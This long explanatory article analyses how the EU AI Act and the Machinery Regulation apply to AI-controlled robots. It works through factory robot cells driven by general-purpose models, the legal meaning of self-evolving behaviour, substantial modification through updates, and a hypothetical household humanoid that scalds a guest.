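The AI that controls the gas burner and the AI that sets the heating schedule have the same declared purpose, but only the burner AI is a safety component. A maker can't change that by rewriting the brochure, though it could by redesigning the burner so that a separate valve cuts off the gas when the AI fails.

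An open-ended model that moves a robot arm will normally come under the failure test. Its supplier offers it for almost any use and doesn't present it as protection against injury, so the purpose test doesn't cover it unless an integrator gives it a protective job, such as watching for people. But if the model misjudges a distance and the arm hits someone, its failure has endangered a person. The draft counts wrong outputs, delays and gradual loss of performance as failures, provided the danger is more than theoretical.

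Failure can be hard to identify in an open-ended model, because it means a departure from what the system should do, and nobody may have written that down. Suppose a user asks the arm to hold a ladder, the model complies, and the ladder slips because the arm is too weak. The model did what the user asked, but whether it also malfunctioned depends on whether it should have refused, which is close to asking what it was for. This problem will arise when a robot accurately carries out a bad request. Most injuries won't raise it, since no one would describe hitting a bystander as correct operation.

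VDMA wanted the AI Act's definition of a safety component to exclude components a product needs in order to function, as machinery law's definition does. A robot arm can't do its job without the model that directs it, so under VDMA's wording the model would arguably have fallen outside the AI Act's definition. Legislators didn't adopt the change, so machine builders must work with two definitions of the same term. Under the draft guidelines, only the AI Act's definition matters for classification.

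The third-party assessment condition may still keep many robots out of the high-risk category. The Machinery Regulation's list of riskier products includes person-detection devices and machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that ensure safety functions, but not robot arms themselves. A camera system that stops the arm when it detects a person is therefore likely to be high-risk, while the model that moves the arm may not be, even though its failure could hurt someone.

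The Commission reads the condition broadly for products on the list. Some makers may avoid a notified body if they apply harmonised standards in full, but the draft still treats AI safety components in their products as high-risk. An AI safety component in a hand-fed wood saw would therefore be high-risk whichever procedure the saw's maker chose. This seems sensible, since makers could otherwise avoid the high-risk category by choosing a different procedure.

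### AI in machines that isn't high-risk

Article 2(2) narrows the AI Act only for high-risk systems, so if the AI in a machine isn't high-risk, the Act's general rules still apply to it. The law firm Cooley lists the rules that the amendment left in force, including the bans on certain practices, the duty to support staff in understanding AI, and the transparency duties in Article 50. For example, a household robot that talks to people must be designed so that they know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

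The Machinery Regulation's ordinary safety requirements will cover such a robot, but the future AI requirements in its Annex III won't, because they are only for high-risk systems.

Read literally, Article 2(2) also exempts high-risk AI in machinery from the transparency duties and even the prohibitions, so a more dangerous system would have fewer duties under the AI Act than a harmless one. The same problem has existed for cars and aircraft since 2024. A court might try to avoid this result, perhaps by treating a robot's conversation software and its motion control as separate AI systems, but that would be difficult if a single model does both jobs.

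### Robot radios, toys and surgical arms

Most robots contain a radio, if only for wifi, and the law on radio equipment stayed in Section A. Some radio equipment needs an outside assessment, for instance where the maker hasn't followed harmonised standards on use of the radio spectrum. A robot with such a radio could then have counted as a Section A product that needs outside assessment, which would have brought its AI back under the full AI Act.

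Article 6(1c) prevents this. If a product needs an outside assessment "solely due to risks other than risks to health and safety", the assessment doesn't count towards high-risk status. The article's examples are radio spectrum and electromagnetic interference. According to the draft guidelines, radio law lets makers assess their own equipment for safety even if they don't use harmonised standards. So a radio should rarely make a robot's AI high-risk.

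A robot with a wireless emergency stop may be an exception. Article 6(1c) covers interference only where it doesn't affect health and safety, and interference that blocks a stop signal clearly does.

Toys are different because toy law also stayed in Section A. If a toy robot has an AI safety component and toy law requires outside assessment, the AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply directly from 2 August 2028. As with machinery, this is true even if the maker can avoid the assessment by applying standards. A feature that only recommends music in a connected toy isn't a safety component, so those requirements don't apply to it.

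Surgical robots are harder to classify because they are both machines and medical devices, and medical devices remain in Section A. *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption*, by the law firm Sidley, suggests that AI that controls arm movement, avoids collisions or limits force may "arguably belong to the machinery layer". AI that recognises tissue or guides the surgeon would more likely belong to the medical device. The maker might then have to assess different functions of one robot under different laws.

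That division looks doubtful for an arm that holds a scalpel, because moving the scalpel is the medical function. Medical device law also starts from the maker's declared use. The same arm can be an ordinary machine when sold for sorting parts and a medical device when sold for surgery, so a sentence in the sales material can determine whether the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly.

### Double regulation or a gap in protection

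The European Commission's November 2025 proposal didn't move machinery out of Section A. In March 2026, the Parliament asked to transfer every law in Section A to Section B. The Council's April note reported "no support in the Council" for this and warned that whole sectors would largely escape the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. The Council's Presidency offered a package of smaller changes and listed fallback options, one of which was to move only some of the laws, such as the Machinery Regulation.

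Talks collapsed on 28 April over this question. According to techUK's *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026), negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after about nine hours. The deal was close to that fallback option. It took machinery out of the AI Act's high-risk rules but left medical devices and radio equipment under them.

Machine builders had campaigned against what they called double regulation. In Plasticportal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, Hartmut Rauen, VDMA's deputy executive director, described the amendment as "the last chance" to avert it. VDMA preferred to keep the original rules if legislators couldn't agree on a real simplification, because a halfway solution might cause even more confusion.

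ZVEI's *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), from the German electrical industry's association, cites a Commission estimate of up to €319,000 in extra costs for a single high-risk AI product. The estimate falls to between €23,850 and €40,400 if a company can reuse its existing risk management and similar systems, though ZVEI expects the real costs to be higher. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), from the technology industry's association, estimates that taking machinery out of the high-risk rules saves a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year.

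The largest of these figures probably overstate what an established machine builder will save. Such a company already assesses risks and keeps technical files, so its savings should be nearer the lower estimate. Most of the requirements are also due to return through machinery law in 2028, along with the cost of meeting them.

For Section A products, the AI Act folds its requirements into the product law's own conformity assessment, so a manufacturer goes through one procedure with two sets of requirements. DIGITALEUROPE's claim that manufacturers will no longer face "double conformity assessment" is therefore also too simple. Companies still had reason to complain, because the Council's Presidency acknowledged that uncertainty about how to combine the two sets kept them from relying on the provisions meant to prevent duplication.

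The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objected in *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, published by Social Europe. The article describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI should detect people and brake. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system doesn't react, and the driver brakes just in time. Afterwards there is no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. ETUC argues that safeguards against this now remain unsettled until August 2028, and that standards can't make up for this because they can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

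ETUC is right about standards, because the presumption of conformity is nearly empty. It fears that a narrower definition of safety component could exclude the forklift's brakes. This seems unfounded for the definition legislators adopted, because a system meant to prevent collisions passes the purpose test and its failure would endanger people too. ETUC also writes that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. This is largely true of training data and bias, although the Regulation has some rules for machines with self-evolving behaviour.

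The amendment postponed the high-risk duties for AI in all Annex I products to 2 August 2028. Forklift makers would therefore have had until then to comply even if machinery had stayed in Section A, which weakens the complaint about the two-year wait.

The greater risk is that the Commission will be late with the delegated act that the machinery requirements depend on, or that the Parliament or the Council will block it. According to ETUC, the Commission had started work on the act by August 2026. The AI Act's own requirements start on a fixed date without any further decision, but the amendment has no fallback for machinery if the delegated act isn't ready. In that case, a company that makes toy robots with high-risk AI would have to meet the AI Act's requirements from 2 August 2028, while a company that makes forklifts with AI brakes would still have no equivalent requirements.

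## A factory robot cell that takes instructions from a general-purpose model

The rest of the Machinery Regulation will apply even if the Commission is late with the new AI requirements. Suppose that in February 2027 a small integrator installs a robot cell in a factory that makes water pumps. A robot cell is an arm with its tools, its controls and the fences or sensors that protect people around it. The integrator has bought the arm from one company and the gripper from another, added cameras, and paid for access to a general-purpose model. When a worker says "put the cracked housings in the blue crate", the model issues function calls that move the arm.

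Few factories seem to have such a cell yet. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) reports that robots running on general AI models remain largely at the research, pilot or early commercial stage. Manufacturers worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but Liu notes that such figures don't show which robots use a general model. Investors expect more such robots. *Physical AI*, by the law firm CMS, mentions a funding round of about €1.2 billion for NEURA Robotics, a German humanoid developer, with the industrial firms Bosch and Schaeffler among the investors.

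A pilot project on a working production line also has to comply with the Machinery Regulation. The research exemption covers only machines built for research and for temporary use in laboratories.

### Who signs for the cell

The robot arm usually arrives as partly completed machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) requires its maker to assess the arm's own risks, compile a technical file, write assembly instructions and sign a declaration of incorporation. The declaration covers only the requirements the maker can meet before anyone chooses a tool or a task.

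The integrator is the manufacturer of the cell, so it signs the EU declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for the whole cell, including whatever the model makes the arm do. It can ask the model supplier for help, but the supplier can't sign in its place because it hasn't made a machine. Machinery law also covers separately sold software if its maker designed or intended it for a safety function, but suppliers of general-purpose models normally don't intend them for that.

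If the factory's own engineers buy the same parts and build the cell themselves, the factory is the manufacturer. It must complete the whole procedure before first using the cell, even if it never sells it.

If the model controls a conveyor as well as the arm, so that both work as one unit towards the same end, the law treats them as an assembly, which is itself machinery. The integrator then has to assess how the machines affect each other. A stop button on the arm must also stop the conveyor if leaving the conveyor running would be dangerous.

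The definition of machinery requires the parts to serve a "specific application", and this cell fits that requirement badly. The European Union explains the term in Recital 21 as "the well-defined operations for which the product is designed". An integrator who declares that the cell does anything a worker asks hasn't described well-defined operations. On a literal reading, the cell wouldn't be machinery. It wouldn't be partly completed machinery either, because nobody plans to build it into something else.

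A court would be unlikely to exempt a working robot from the law because its maker described it vaguely. The technical file and the manual must also describe the intended use, so the integrator has to name an application, even though the model could be used for almost any.

### Starting a machine by talking to it

The risk assessment follows the same steps as the saw maker's, but spoken orders add problems that a saw doesn't have.

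Under Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, a machine may normally start only when somebody deliberately operates a control device provided for that purpose. A machine in automatic mode may start unprompted as long as this isn't dangerous. A microphone could perhaps count as a control device, but it also picks up the radio and nearby conversations. The integrator has to plan for these sounds, since foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to a hazardous situation.

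When a control can trigger several different actions, another rule requires the machine to clearly display the action it is about to perform and, where necessary, wait for confirmation. A microphone connected to a general-purpose model can trigger more actions than a lever or button. A well-designed cell would therefore show "move six housings to the blue crate" on a screen and wait for the worker to press a button. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should produce that text from the function calls, because a model can describe one action and issue the calls for another.

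The worker must also be able to check, from wherever they give the order, that nobody is in the danger zone. If they can't, the control system must block the start while someone is there, or at least give a warning and enough time to leave. Without one of these measures, a worker with a headset could start the arm from the canteen while a colleague is cleaning the gripper.

The paperwork may be harder for a small integrator than any of this. If safety-related operations depend on sensor data, the technical file must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how it was developed and tested. Authorities can also ask for the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if they need it to check compliance. The integrator has none of this material for a model it rents, and since the July amendment it can't rely on the AI Act for a written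 agreement with the supplier. It therefore has a strong reason to keep the model out of anything classed as safety-related in the file.

### A defined task for a model that accepts any task

Annex III requires that machines with self-evolving behaviour stay within a defined task and movement space, and that it be possible to correct them at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep this data available for a year.

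The Regulation doesn't specify who defines the task or how precisely. In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, Mahler (2024) points out that users often decide what a robot does and where, and that both can change with a new command, a software update or a new hand. Mahler expects technical standards to settle the details.

The integrator must define the arm's task in advance, because the limits of a machine are part of the manufacturer's risk assessment, which has to be finished before the first order. If each spoken order could define the task, the arm would never leave its task as long as it followed orders, and the limit would have no effect on the machines where it matters most.

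The machine's actions can vary, however, as long as the task stays the same. Recital 12 describes machines that work on defined tasks but "can learn to perform new actions in this context". For the pump factory, a workable definition might be picking up, turning and putting down pump housings of up to five kilograms, inside the fence, with the supplied gripper. The model could choose how to do this. Passing someone a can of solvent would be outside the task, even if the arm could lift the can. A definition such as "handling objects" would probably be too broad, because nobody could list the hazards of every object.

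The limit applies to the control system, so a sentence in the manual isn't enough. Software between the model and the arm can reject function calls for objects that aren't on a list. This check is weak if the model also identifies the objects, since a model that mistakes a can for a housing will send a call for a housing. Making sure that only housings reach the cell is safer.

### Are frozen weights self-evolving?

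All of this depends on whether the model counts as self-evolving. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Suppliers normally freeze them before release, so the model doesn't learn from the factory as a new employee would.

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", but it uses the phrase in its limit on task and movement space and in Part A of Annex I. Part A requires an outside assessment of machine-learning systems that have self-evolving behaviour and ensure safety functions.

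Intertek (2025), a certification company, reads the phrase broadly enough to include even a frozen network, because the network's behaviour came from learning and can be hard to predict in new situations. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it would gain from this reading. But Recital 54 offers some support for it. The recital lists data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for the outside assessment, and a frozen network can have all four.

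The law's wording suggests that software made with machine learning is not necessarily self-evolving. Annex I covers self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", and the self-evolving condition would be redundant if everything made with machine learning met it. Annex III refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to the intended evolution of its behaviour during its life. Most directly, Recital 55 excludes "software incapable of learning or evolving" from the outside assessment.

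But the recital also describes the excluded software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen general-purpose model can't learn in the ordinary sense, yet nobody programmed it only for certain functions. It therefore fits neither of the two kinds of software the legislators seem to have had in mind.

A general-purpose model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Suppose a worker says, "from now on, pass me the housings over the rail". The integrator's software saves the instruction, and the model reads it before every later order, so the arm moves differently from then on. The law refers to behaviour or logic, doesn't mention weights, and covers partial self-evolution, so a cell with this sort of memory looks self-evolving. The narrow reading is stronger if the integrator switches off the memory and keeps to one version of the model.

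Memory causes a further problem because Annex III requires manufacturers to prevent the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. If passing parts over the rail brings the arm close enough to hit someone's head, the software should have rejected Monday's instruction.

There is no official answer yet on whether such a model is self-evolving. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had released four chapters of its new guide by 11 November 2026. The chapter on control systems covers cyberattacks and software logs. The editorial group hadn't fully approved the draft on AI safety functions, and the guide won't be binding. Until there is an answer, an integrator whose safety function depends on a model would be wise to assume that the model is self-evolving. If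 it wrongly assumes otherwise, it will have sold a cell without a compulsory assessment.

### Five programs, free movement, or slowing near people

How much the dispute matters depends on the job the integrator gives the model. The main technical standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, also matters, and has one part for robot makers and another for integrators who build cells. The 2025 edition includes earlier guidance on how hard a robot may press or strike a person, and is more explicit about how reliable safety functions must be.

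At the end of June 2026, the EU's Official Journal hadn't yet listed the new edition as a harmonised standard, so CMS warns that following it gives no presumption of conformity. An integrator can still use it as evidence in the technical file. Even a later listing might not cover every requirement. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record a review of about 670 older standards, with restrictions to follow where those standards don't cover new requirements such as AI safety.

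| The model's job | Who signs | Outside body? | Use of ISO 10218:2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among five validated programs | The integrator | No | Covers the cell much like any other with five known tasks |
| Setting movements within limits that a separate safety controller enforces | The integrator for the cell, and the controller's maker for the controller | Not for the cell | Helps to set the limits on speed, distance and force |
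| Deciding when to slow near people | The integrator | Yes for the slowing system, if the model is self-evolving | Sets a level of reliability that the model may be unable to show |

The integrator writes and tests five programs, and the model only matches a spoken order to one of them. If the model picks the wrong program, the arm still does a job the integrator has already assessed, and the fence still protects the worker. The cell isn't in any Annex I category, so the integrator can assess it alone, even without harmonised standards. Because the five programs define the task, the limit on task and movement space is easy to meet.

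Tested programs can still be dangerous when run in the wrong order. If program four is written for an empty gripper and the model selects it while the arm is holding a housing, the arm may drop the housing or drive it into the table. Ordinary software should check each program's starting conditions and block the program if they aren't met.

**Movements within enforced limits.** Here the model chooses where the arm goes and how it grasps things. A safety controller, a separate and much simpler computer, monitors the arm's position and speed and receives signals from a scanner that detects people. If the arm leaves its zone, moves too fast or gets too close to someone, the controller stops it. The model sends no commands to the controller and can't change its limits.

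The integrator signs the declaration of conformity for the cell, while the makers of the safety controller and the scanner sign the declarations for their own products. Both products are in Part B of Annex I, the controller as a logic unit for safety functions and the scanner as a device that detects people. The maker of a Part B product can avoid assessment by an outside body only by fully applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Containing these products does not by itself mean that the cell needs an outside assessment.

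This result depends on keeping the two systems apart. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, a system also performs a safety function if it controls or supervises another system that performs one. Machinery law has its own definition, but it would probably lead to the same conclusion. If the integrator lets the model raise the speed limit whenever the area looks empty, the model performs a safety function.

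This cell has no separate scanner. The model uses camera images to determine when the arm should slow down near people. Slowing the arm reduces the risk of injury, so this is a safety function, and the integrator has assigned it to the model regardless of what the model supplier intended.

If the model is self-evolving, an outside body must assess the slowing system, though not the rest of the cell. The integrator can't avoid this by following standards, because Part A of Annex I doesn't allow self-assessment. The outside body can examine a sample design, approve the integrator's whole quality system or check the individual cell. It would presumably want the supplier to explain how it trained and tested the model, and to keep the version the same. A supplier that serves thousands of customers from a data centre may not agree to either.

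On the narrow reading, a frozen model without memory might need no outside assessment. Part B lists devices that detect people, but a function inside the cell arguably isn't a separate device. Only Part A expressly includes embedded systems. A scanner with simple, well-understood electronics could then face stricter scrutiny than a general-purpose model doing the same job. This disparity is a good argument for the broad reading, at least for safety functions.

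*Beyond Software* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, suggests that autonomous AI robots are likely to use their AI for safety functions as well. That may prove true of many robots, but designers can choose otherwise, as in the cell with a separate safety controller.

It is also hard to see how the integrator could prove that the model is reliable enough. Engineers often require a safety function to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. They can calculate this rate for ordinary electronics from the known failure rates of the parts. A neural network has no comparable parts, so the integrator would have to rely on testing. To be 95% confident of that rate, the integrator would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years on a single cell. A hundred identical cells could accumulate those hours in about three and a half years, provided nobody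 updated the model in the meantime.

Slowing down may not be the right response, because Annex III requires protective devices to prevent people from reaching moving parts while they move, and a slow arm is still moving. But Annex III also provides for machines that share space and interact with people. The best way to reconcile these rules is probably to make contact harmless through low force and rounded surfaces, so that the arm doesn't need a protective device against contact. This works for a padded gripper holding a plastic housing, but not for one holding a sheet of metal.

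### When the factory changes the cell

A later change can move the manufacturer's duties to someone else. Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer of the affected machinery, must carry out a new conformity assessment and must declare conformity on their own responsibility. A change counts as substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the sale or first use.
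- The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system, or new measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Suppose the factory replaces the gripper with a spinning blade to trim the housings. The blade creates a new hazard, and the factory needs a guard that stops the blade when opened. The guard has to communicate with the safety controller, so the factory becomes the manufacturer of the modified cell.

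If the factory instead edits the model's standing instructions so that the arm also handles glass jars, it is less clear whether this is a substantial modification. Broken glass is a new hazard, and a digital change can count. But if a fixed plastic screen is enough to protect people, nobody has to alter the safety control system, and the change probably isn't substantial. An order to pick up one jar is a use of the machine, not a modification, though perhaps a use that the integrator should have foreseen.

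The result depends partly on how the integrator described the cell. An integrator that sold it for handling pump housings didn't plan for glass jars. But if it sold the cell for anything a worker might ask, it will struggle to argue that it didn't foresee the jars, and it keeps the manufacturer's duties. A vague declaration can therefore put an integrator in a worse position than a precise one, much as broad advertising can under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act.

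Model updates are harder to classify. The supplier may replace the model without knowing that a robot arm depends on it. Read literally, the law could make the supplier the cell's manufacturer if the update made new guards necessary. This is unlikely in practice, because any integrator that uses a hosted model should expect updates, and Recital 32 requires the risk assessment to cover the updates that the manufacturer foresees. But the integrator can't test future versions, so it can only show that the cell will be safe whatever the next version does, or have the supplier keep the old version running.

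An older cell may get a general-purpose model without a new declaration of conformity. Suppose a factory hires an integrator to make a fenced cell from 2021 respond to spoken orders. CMS notes that a substantial modification can turn an integrator into a manufacturer. But if the old fence and interlocked door still protect everyone, the change isn't substantial. The old declaration then remains in place, although whoever signed it had never considered that a language model might control the arm. The integrator should still check that the fence can withstand any object the arm might now throw.

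The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who become manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that *might* affect its compliance. A dealer that adds a model to robot arms before reselling them could meet this threshold with a much smaller change than a factory that adds one for its own use.

### How far a separate safety controller helps

Many engineers would reply that an independent safety controller removes most of these difficulties. They would treat the model like an untrained worker with a joystick. Nobody has to predict what the worker will do if the joystick can't move the arm out of its zone, faster than a safe speed or into a person.

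The integrator can then assess a single worst case instead of an endless list of tasks. The integrator assumes that the arm may make any movement within its limits at any moment, with the heaviest permitted load, and checks whether anyone could get hurt. If no one could, it doesn't matter whether the model was sorting housings as intended or had misunderstood an instruction. The assessment also holds when the supplier updates the model. This approach fits Annex III well, because the law requires that errors in a control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations, but doesn't require the logic to be free of errors.

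The engineers are largely right about a fenced cell that handles a known set of parts. By the same argument, the model's openness is less of a problem in a factory than the definition of intended use would suggest, because the factory can control who enters, what arrives on the conveyor and which tools the arm can reach.

But the controller measures only movement, so it would miss a danger like the humanoid's glass of milk on a tilted table. It can't distinguish a pump housing from an open can of solvent of the same weight, and a force that is harmless with a padded gripper can cut someone if the gripper is holding a blade. These context-dependent hazards are much more common in a home. In the factory, the integrator can deal with most of them by keeping dangerous objects away from the arm, but that restricts the task as well as the movement.

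Stopping can also be dangerous. An arm that freezes may keep someone's hand pinned against the table, and a gripper that loses power may drop its load. Annex III requires that held pieces don't fall and that an emergency stop doesn't create additional risks. The integrator therefore has to design a safe way to stop for every kind of load, which is another reason to keep the list of loads short.

The controller also has to be independent of the model in practice. If the safety scanner and the model share a camera, one dirty lens can blind both. If the controller and the model are on the same network, an attacker who gets into one may reach the other. The new Annex III rules on protection against corruption cover such attacks, but at the April meeting the European Commission and its experts were still waiting for the main standard on the subject, which was planned for publication in October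 2026.

It isn't even settled how far sensors may replace fences. At the same meeting, France objected to a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety. The draft would allow alternatives where physical guards aren't practical, which France said seemed incompatible with the Regulation. Some participants replied that guards shouldn't be the only acceptable solution. Annex III lists protective devices among the options for dangerous moving parts, so the text gives some support to an open cell with a scanner, but an integrator that removes the fence should still expect to justify doing so.

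The limits may also become a commercial problem. If people work near the arm, limits set for the worst case keep it slow all day, even when the area is empty. To recover the lost output, someone will suggest letting the model speed up the arm when it detects nobody nearby. That small software change would give the model a safety function and raise the unresolved question of the outside assessment.

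## A household humanoid that injures someone

A family that buys a robot to work in the kitchen can't keep open cans and sharp tools away from it, as a factory can with a robot arm, and the family's guests won't have read the manual. Suppose a family in the EU buys a humanoid in March 2027. The maker sells it for housework in general, and at first it can open doors, fold laundry and put dishes away. In October an update adds the ability to help with cooking. One evening somebody asks it to drain the pasta. A visiting friend steps back from the table, the robot detects her and stops at once, and boiling water spills out of the pan onto her arm.

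Few humanoids do housework yet. Nisevic and Ge (2026), in *When a Robot Kicks a Child*, put worldwide installations at about 16,000 in 2025 and expect the running total to pass 100,000 by 2027. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) gives a higher 2025 estimate of about 20,000 from Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics firm LinkerBot. Zhou thinks only a few thousand of them actually work and that people bought most of the rest for entertainment.

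The accident that drew the most attention happened in June 2026, when a humanoid performing martial arts at a public show kicked a young child. Malayil, in *Viral*, identifies the robot as a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and says it hit the child in the stomach with a roundhouse kick. The child wasn't seriously hurt. Six months earlier, another G1 had kicked an engineer during a motion test, according to the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025).

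Nisevic and Ge think the public debate started in the wrong place by asking who should pay. They would first ask why the robot was able to hurt a child: whether it could perceive the child, whether its safety limits were right and whether anyone was really in control. That is the right order for a regulator, but an EU court deciding who pays would have to ask much the same questions, because a maker's liability depends on whether the robot was as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

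### Housework as an intended use

EU law has no category for humanoids. SKW Schwarz's *Physical AI and Humanoid Robots as a New Regulatory Reality* (2026), a law firm's overview, treats them as machinery in general, so the maker has to declare an intended use and assess its risks. Makers differ widely in how much they declare in their documents.

NEO, a home robot from the US company 1X, has the broadest description. On its sales page, *NEO*, 1X invites owners to give the robot a list of chores and come back to a cleaner home, and calls it "perfect for people and the home". Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), the robot is for "personal, domestic use only", and the specifications on the site are only a general illustration. NEO costs at least $20,000 to buy or about $500 a month to rent. OODA Loop's *1X NEO* reports that the first private customers in the US should get theirs by the end of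 2026. Other markets are due to follow in 2027, according to Humanoid Guide.

NEO's advertising promises more than the robot can do. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it in 2025, it did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Fortune (2025). In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) describes new hands with touch sensors and force control, but thinks NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

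Unitree's G1 is already on sale through European dealers. The company's *G1 User Manual* calls it "a civilian robot", which excludes military use but little else, and asks users not to modify it dangerously or use it in a hazardous manner. Legit's *Disclaimer and Safety Instructions*, a safety sheet on a Slovenian trade site, is stricter and says Unitree's humanoids aren't toys and aren't for anyone under 18. Yet Beijing Municipal Government's *Say Hi to Robot Buddies!*, about Unitree's new shop, lists the G1 among the company's "consumer-oriented robots" and invites customers to watch performances up close. *Precautions*, from the humanoid maker UBTECH, declares a much narrower purpose.

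| Document | Declared use | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1X, NEO sales page | Household chores and conversation | No particular chore |
| 1X, pre-order terms | Personal, domestic use | Business use and resale |
| Unitree, G1 manual | Civilian use | Dangerous modifications and hazardous use |
| UBTECH, precautions | Scientific research and education, by adults | Any scenario the manual doesn't describe |

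"Household tasks" can be the heading of an intended use, but it is too broad to be the full description, as is "handling objects" for the factory arm. Housework includes frying, ironing, cleaning a toilet with bleach and, in some families, lifting a toddler out of the bath.

Manufacturers can sell a kitchen knife without listing the foods it may cut, or a car without listing destinations, because the user judges how to use it each time. The maker of a humanoid supplies that judgement as part of the product, so it has to find out how good the judgement is, and it can only do that for particular tasks.

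1X's NEO is supposed to do the chores it knows by itself. For any other chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely. A maker could use such a list of known chores as its declaration of intended purpose and assess each chore separately, including the weight and temperature of the objects and who is likely to be nearby. "Putting away dishes" might then cover plates but exclude carving knives. The software would have to refuse anything the declaration doesn't cover.

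Remote control would need a separate assessment. The employee sees the kitchen only through the robot's cameras. 1X also advertises that owners can pilot NEO from anywhere with a phone app and a headset, and an owner who is steering the hands directly isn't limited to a list of chores.

A maker that copied UBTECH's sentence into its manual but kept advertising chores would gain very little, because the advertising makes the chores foreseeable and the risk assessment has to cover them anyway. The narrow sentence is more useful to a company that sells only to laboratories and schools, trains the buyers and advertises accordingly.

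### A hot pan within every speed limit

Much of NEO's safety design is about physical contact. The body is soft, covers over the joints keep fingers out, and 1X gives a head injury criterion below 250. This is a crash-testing measure calculated from how sharply a head speeds up or slows down in a collision and for how long. The figure is useful because the robot weighs 30 kilograms and its hands can move at 8 metres per second (about 29 kilometres an hour), although software can keep it far below its top speed near people.

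None of these figures helps the friend with the burned arm, because the robot never touched her. It moved slowly, gripped the pan firmly and stopped when it detected a person, as a factory arm should. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* makes the same point with a kettle, whose tilt and flow are identical whether the boiling water goes into a mug or onto a child's hand.

Stopping is a particular problem for a humanoid. A factory arm's brakes can hold it in place if it loses power, but a robot on two legs may fall. NEO weighs 30 kilograms and can carry another 25, so a child could be hit by 55 kilograms if it fell on them. Fortune notes that NEO sometimes falls over even when it hasn't been stopped.

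Some injuries will happen when the robot isn't moving. It may leave a pan on the hob with the handle sticking out, and a toddler may pull it down ten minutes later. It may put bleach on a low shelf, or mop a floor without warning anyone that it is wet. A safety controller that monitors speed, force and distance would detect no fault in any of these cases.

A maker can still reduce many of these risks by ordinary means. It can stop the robot from carrying hot liquids, or allow it to carry them only in a container with a locking lid. It can also add a temperature sensor to the hand and make the robot stop more gently when it is carrying a full pan. But the maker will take these measures only if it has thought of hot liquids, so the list of chores matters. The maker relies on the model to handle unlisted hazards safely.

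In March 2025, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests that judgement using dangerous situations generated from images of real scenes and hospital injury reports. A model has to judge whether an action or instruction is acceptable, and researchers compare its answers with human judgements. The best result in the original paper was 84.3% agreement, achieved by giving the model a set of automatically generated written rules. An upgrade in September 2025 added video.

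Models have improved a great deal since then, but even a near-perfect score would leave a gap in a risk assessment. The benchmark measures whether a model recognises a danger presented to it. A household robot also has to notice the danger through its own cameras while doing something else, and then move in a way that removes it. The robot that hurt the friend in the kitchen correctly recognised the danger of a collision but responded to it wrongly. The score also can't be converted into injuries per thousand hours of housework, which is closer to what an assessor needs.

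### When an update makes a different product

1X promises a robot that "learns and unlocks new capabilities". The *R1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, a German dealer, similarly tells buyers of another Unitree humanoid that some features will arrive in later updates and that they should understand the current limitations before buying. Once a robot has learned enough new things, it is no longer the robot that its maker assessed.

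Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a substantially modified product can count as a new one. If product-safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, the Directive uses that threshold. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and also changes or increases the danger.

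From January 2027, machinery law will have its own threshold for substantial modification, which the cooking update would have to meet. The update is a digital change made after the sale, and hot water is a new hazard for a robot that used to fold laundry. The robot may well need new protective functions in its safety control system. But the threshold also requires that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan the change, and this condition is difficult to apply because makers plan all the updates they send out. On a literal reading, a maker could never substantially modify its own robot.

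The maker's own plans can't always prevent a modification from being substantial. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), read with its recitals, expressly discusses substantial modifications by the original manufacturer, through updates and even through an AI system's continuous learning. Those passages would be nearly pointless for machines otherwise. A more sensible test is what the maker had planned and assessed when it sold the robot. Under that test, an update that improves the robot's balance leaves it the same product. Adding cooking probably makes it a new one if the original assessment covered only laundry and dishes, and a bare promise that the robot will "grow" shouldn't count as having planned for it to handle boiling water.

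Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) reads machinery law in a compatible way. The firm expects makers of self-evolving consumer robots to document both what the robot can do now and its reasonably foreseeable future states. A maker that has done so in detail can release the cooking update without creating a new product, and will already have considered the risks of cooking pasta.

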